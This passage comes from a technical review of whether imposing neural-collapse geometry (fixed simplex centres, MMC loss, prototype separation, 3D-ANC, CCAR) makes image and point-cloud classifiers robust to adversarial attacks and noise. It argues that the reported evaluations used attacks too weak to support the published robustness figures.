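| Adversarial (targeted), MMC loss | 83.0 | 53.5 | 67.0 | 83.5 |
| Adversarial (untargeted), cross-entropy | 80.9 | 53.9 | 69.4 | 78.9 |
| Adversarial (untargeted), MMC loss | 81.8 | 55.0 | 70.1 | 80.3 |

The third row comes closest to testing the 2020 claim directly. Those networks used ordinary cross-entropy with a last layer fixed as a simplex, which is the arrangement that neural collapse approaches. The targeted attack still reduced their accuracy to at most 1 per cent, as it did for a network without fixed centres.

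The MMC networks did much better in these tests, but most of their gain does not require the simplex. With centres in random directions, accuracy under the untargeted attack was 14.8 points higher than with cross-entropy. The simplex added another 6.4 points. However, random centres are already fairly well spaced. In 64 dimensions, for example, the closest two of ten random centres of length 1 would typically be about 1.2 apart, compared with 1.49 in a simplex. The 6.4 points are therefore the gain from replacing fairly good spacing with the best spacing.

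Adversarial training reduces the benefit further. When Pang and colleagues trained against untargeted attacks, the MMC loss raised accuracy by about one point under either attack. When they trained against targeted attacks, it raised accuracy by 5.7 points under the untargeted attack but lowered it by 2.8 under the targeted one. With changes of up to 16/255, twice the size used in training, the MMC loss raised accuracy under the untargeted attack from 16.0 to 45.1 per cent after targeted training, and from 21.5 to 27.7 per cent after untargeted training.

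The results for random noise are more reliable, because noise cannot fail the way an attack can. The MMC loss raised accuracy under noise by 17.3 points. This is the best evidence so far that imposing the geometry helps against pixel noise, but the simplex may not account for most of the gain. With cross-entropy, fixed simplex centres raised accuracy by only 5.9 points, and nobody tested random centres with noise. Adversarial training with ordinary cross-entropy raised it by about 30 points without imposed centres.

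### Signs that the attacks were too weak

At 16/255, the MMC network without adversarial training kept 17.5 per cent accuracy under the untargeted attack but only 13.4 per cent under the targeted one. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, so the strongest possible untargeted attack should lower accuracy at least as much as a targeted one. The untargeted attack used here must have missed perturbations that would have worked.

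One likely reason is that it was designed to move the features as far as possible from the correct centre. A feature vector can move far from its centre without getting closer to any other. For instance, if it moves straight outwards to twice its original length, the MMC loss rises from 0 to 50 but the decision stays the same. Reaching the boundary with another class takes a shift of only 7.45, which raises the loss to 28.

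The study's other measurements also suggest that the attacks missed many perturbations. Pang and colleagues used an attack that looks for the shortest successful change, and for the MMC network the average Euclidean length was 0.17. By the bell-curve estimate in the previous section, an image that withstands every change of 8/255 per colour value should need a Euclidean change of about

$$44\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 1.4 .$$

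If 24.8 per cent of the images were that robust, they alone would bring the average to 0.34, twice the measured value. For the network that Pang and colleagues trained with cross-entropy against targeted attacks, the same rough estimate gives 0.66, close to the measured average of 0.63. Many of the images that seemed to survive PGD on the MMC network would therefore probably not survive a better attack.

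Accuracy under a single attack can overstate a network's robustness, even when the attack works fairly well. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend running many attacks and using the most successful one for each image. Suppose one attack fools the network on the first 75 of 100 images and another fools it on the last 75. Accuracy is 25 per cent under either attack alone, but zero when the more successful attack is used for each image.

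Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, later circumvented thirteen recently published defences, including the MMC loss, whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. The 24.8 per cent in the table is therefore not a reliable measure of robustness. They add that no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen and that adaptive attacks always need careful tuning to the defence. An inventor's own unsuccessful adaptive attack is thus fairly weak evidence that a defence works.

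### Moving prototypes at several depths

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, let the centres move but added a term that pushes them apart. Writing $v_c$ for the trainable centre, or prototype, of class $c$, their loss for one image is

$$\|h-v_y\| \;-\; \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\neq y}\Big(\|h-v_j\| + \|v_y-v_j\|\Big).$$

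For any prototypes, the collapsed state again minimises this loss. By the triangle inequality, $\|h-v_j\|$ is at most $\|h-v_y\|+\|v_y-v_j\|$. Moving the feature vector away from its own prototype therefore adds at least as much to the first term as to the average distance from the other prototypes. At $h=v_y$, the loss equals minus twice the average distance from that prototype to the others.

This minimum has no lower limit, because doubling all the features and prototypes doubles the negative value. The network can therefore keep lowering the loss just by making its feature vectors longer.

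Mustafa and colleagues justify the method by considering the set of feature vectors that an attacker can reach from each image. They argue that the attack must fail if the sets for images of different classes do not overlap. But the loss does not limit the feature map's Lipschitz constant, so the sets can grow along with the spacing between class centres.

They added the loss to cross-entropy at three depths of a 110-layer ResNet and attacked the network with ten steps of PGD. The table compares its percentage accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 test images with their figures for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

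| Limit per colour value | Separation only | Adversarial training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 75.7 |
| 0.02 | 39.3 | 48.5 | 58.5 |
| 0.03 | 27.2 | 43.7 | 46.7 |

Separation alone did worse than adversarial training alone at all three limits, although its gain looks large compared with an ordinary network, which had 0.01 per cent accuracy at the largest limit. The paper's headline result of 46.7 per cent comes from using both separation and adversarial training.

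It is unclear whether the prototypes improved adversarial training. The network in the last column was trained on a mixture of unaltered and attacked images, with limits that varied from 0.01 to 0.05. The paper has no comparison network trained on the same mixture without the prototype loss, so the training recipe could account for some or all of the difference.

Mustafa and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that took the prototype loss into account. At the largest limit, it lowered accuracy only from 27.2 to 27.1 per cent for separation alone, and from 46.7 to 44.8 per cent for both methods together. However, the PGD settings restricted the search. Each step was a tenth of the limit and the attack started from a random point, so ten steps could not move a colour value from one end of its permitted range to the other.

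They also checked for misleading gradients in three ways. Multi-step attacks worked better than single-step ones, attacks with full knowledge of the network worked better than attacks transferred from another network, and larger changes lowered accuracy further. These checks can expose a badly malfunctioning attack, but they cannot show that an attack is close to the best possible. The MMC defence passed the last two checks, and Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented it.

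When Mustafa and colleagues applied the prototype loss only to the features just before the final layer, accuracy under attack was 13.6 per cent. Also applying it at the next earlier position raised accuracy to 20.7 per cent, and using all three positions raised it to 27.2 per cent. About half of the reported gain therefore came from separating the classes earlier in the network, which the four properties of neural collapse do not describe.

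### A fixed simplex for three-dimensional objects

In *3D-ANC*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) refer directly to neural collapse and impose its geometry on networks that recognise point clouds. A point cloud represents an object, such as a chair, as a set of points in space. An attacker can move, add or delete points.

They replace the last layer with a simplex of weight vectors $w_c$ and train the features with

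$$L_{\text{dot}} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{E_W E_H}}\Big(\langle w_y,h\rangle - \sqrt{E_W E_H}\Big)^2 ,$$

where $\sqrt{E_W}$ and $\sqrt{E_H}$ are the greatest lengths allowed for the weight and feature vectors. Two vectors within these limits can have an inner product of $\sqrt{E_W E_H}$ only if both have their greatest length and point in the same direction. Zero loss therefore means that every training object lies at the simplex corner for its class.

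Two additions make the method more flexible. The simplex can rotate during training while keeping its shape, which helps when some classes have many more examples than others. A second loss pulls each feature vector towards the average direction of its own class and away from that of the nearest wrong class.

The main tests used three networks (PointNet, DGCNN and PCT, a point-cloud transformer) on ModelNet40, a collection of objects from 40 classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five attacks, with accuracy on unaltered objects in brackets.

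| Network | Ordinary | Simplex layer only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 39.5 (86.2) | 77.6 (85.6) | 78.8 (87.1) |
| DGCNN | 27.2 (88.9) | 74.7 (86.7) | 80.9 (90.9) |
| PCT | 47.5 (89.6) | 75.8 (90.5) | 77.3 (91.0) |

These gains are much larger than those for photographs, and nearly all of them appear with the simplex layer alone, but that version also replaced the ordinary loss with $L_{\text{dot}}$. The results don't include a network with the same loss and a fixed layer of random directions. In the experiments by Pang and colleagues, random centres accounted for most of the gain, so the simplex may again matter less than the change of loss.

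Huang and colleagues did not adapt any of the nine attacks they used to their defence. They tuned the attacks on a small validation set but kept the attacks' original objectives. One attack reduced the ordinary DGCNN to zero accuracy but left the protected version at 84.3 per cent, 6.6 points below its accuracy on unaltered objects. The protected network may be extremely robust to that attack, or the attack may be following a poor gradient. Like squared error, $L_{\text{dot}}$ trains a score towards a fixed target, and training with squared error appeared to interfere with DeepFool. Only an attack designed for this network could settle the question.

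The protected networks also remove outlying points from each object before classifying it, and the paper does not say whether the attacks accounted for this step. Removing outliers raised an ordinary network's average accuracy under attack by only 4 to 6 points on ModelNet40, so this step probably does not explain the whole gain. It could still have made the attacks less effective on the protected networks.

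The results were less favourable against four other attacks, which try to preserve the object's visible shape. The full method averaged 63.6 per cent on PointNet, 54.8 on DGCNN and 56.8 on PCT. One of these attacks reduced DGCNN to 28.4 per cent and PCT to 24.6 per cent, and on both networks PointCutMix, which trains on mixtures of two objects, did better. Robustness therefore varied greatly between attacks, even though none of them was designed for this defence.

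The comparison with adversarial training is not very informative either, because the version tested clearly worked badly. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned networks on examples from one attack, and the resulting PointNet was only 15.1 per cent accurate under that same attack. Its average accuracy over the five attacks was 25.3 per cent, below the ordinary network's 39.5 per cent.

Huang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy under attack and how well the features cluster by class, across nine versions of PointNet. The five versions without a simplex layer had average accuracies between 25 and 45 per cent, and the four with one had between 71 and 79 per cent. With a gap this large, accuracy will correlate strongly with almost anything that differs between the two groups, including the loss function.

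### Separate blocks of features

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, argue for a different geometry. They give each class its own block of features and penalise activity outside it. If $O_y$ is the set of features outside the block for class $y$, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{CCAR}} = \frac{1}{|O_y|}\sum_{j\in O_y} h_j^2 ,$$

which they multiply by 3 and add to cross-entropy. With 512 features and 100 classes, each class gets five features, and the penalty suppresses the remaining twelve for every image.

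The penalty is zero when an image uses only its class's block, so images of one class can still differ within those five features. Samanta and colleagues prefer this to full collapse because it keeps information about differences within a class. They also argue that confining each class to particular features, instead of spreading it over all of them as in a simplex, leaves empty directions that absorb perturbations.

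The two arrangements of centres are more alike than this suggests. Centres in separate blocks are at right angles to each other. If they have equal lengths and one measures them from their global mean, as NC2 does, they form an exact simplex. For $C$ centres of length 1, the inner product between two different ones becomes $-1/C$ and the squared length becomes $1-1/C$, so the cosine is

$$\frac{-1/C}{1-1/C} = -\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

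Which features hold the blocks also cannot matter for robustness, because rotating all the feature vectors and the last layer together mixes the blocks but leaves every score unchanged for every possible image. Any benefit must come from how the penalty changes the feature map during training.

Samanta and colleagues prove that shifting a feature vector inside its block by up to a certain length does not change its predicted class, assuming that the last layer's weights are aligned with the blocks. They call this certified robustness, but like the safe radius of the simplex, it only covers changes to the feature vector and does not limit how far a change to the pixels can move that vector.

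Samanta and colleagues tested 18-layer ResNets on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The CCAR network was more accurate than an ordinary one under Gaussian noise and under a single-step attack, but the two were about equally accurate under 20 steps of PGD. Samanta and colleagues accept that the geometry does not make the network resist multi-step attacks. They did not try an adaptive attack, which could only lower the CCAR network's accuracy further.

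Even CCAR's advantage on noisy images is hard to interpret. Samanta and colleagues trained both networks with 40 per cent label noise, which CCAR handles better than cross-entropy does. At that level of label noise, a linear classifier fitted to the frozen features had an accuracy of 80.5 per cent with CCAR and 76.2 per cent with cross-entropy on images without added noise. Some of CCAR's apparent robustness to image noise could therefore come from its higher accuracy on clean images.

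### Accuracy on unaltered inputs

The same experiments also test whether imposing the geometry improves accuracy on new data, a comparison that weak attacks cannot distort. Most of the differences are small. The MMC loss with simplex centres lowered accuracy from 92.9 to 92.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 72.9 to 71.9 per cent on CIFAR-100. The prototype loss without adversarial training raised accuracy on MNIST and SVHN and lowered it on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, by less than one point in each case.

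For point clouds, the simplex layer alone lowered accuracy in two of the three networks. The full method improved all three on ModelNet40, by 0.9 to 2.0 points. On ShapeNet, a second collection of objects, DGCNN gained 1.5 points, but PCT lost 1.5 and PointNet lost 4.5.

CCAR has the most favourable results. With correct training labels, it raised accuracy from 74.5 to 75.7 per cent on CIFAR-100 and from 77.6 to 80.6 per cent on ImageNet-100. Another comparison in the same paper, also with correct labels, shows a gain of only 0.8 points. CCAR lets images vary within their class's block, so its results are not evidence that tighter clusters improve accuracy.

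These comparisons would miss a benefit of well-separated class centres if ordinary networks had them too. A network trained with cross-entropy for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 may have largely collapsed by itself, and imposing the simplex would then change its final geometry very little. Pang and colleagues did not measure collapse in their cross-entropy networks. If those networks had collapsed, the similar accuracy is unsurprising, but the shared geometry cannot explain the higher robustness reported for the MMC loss.
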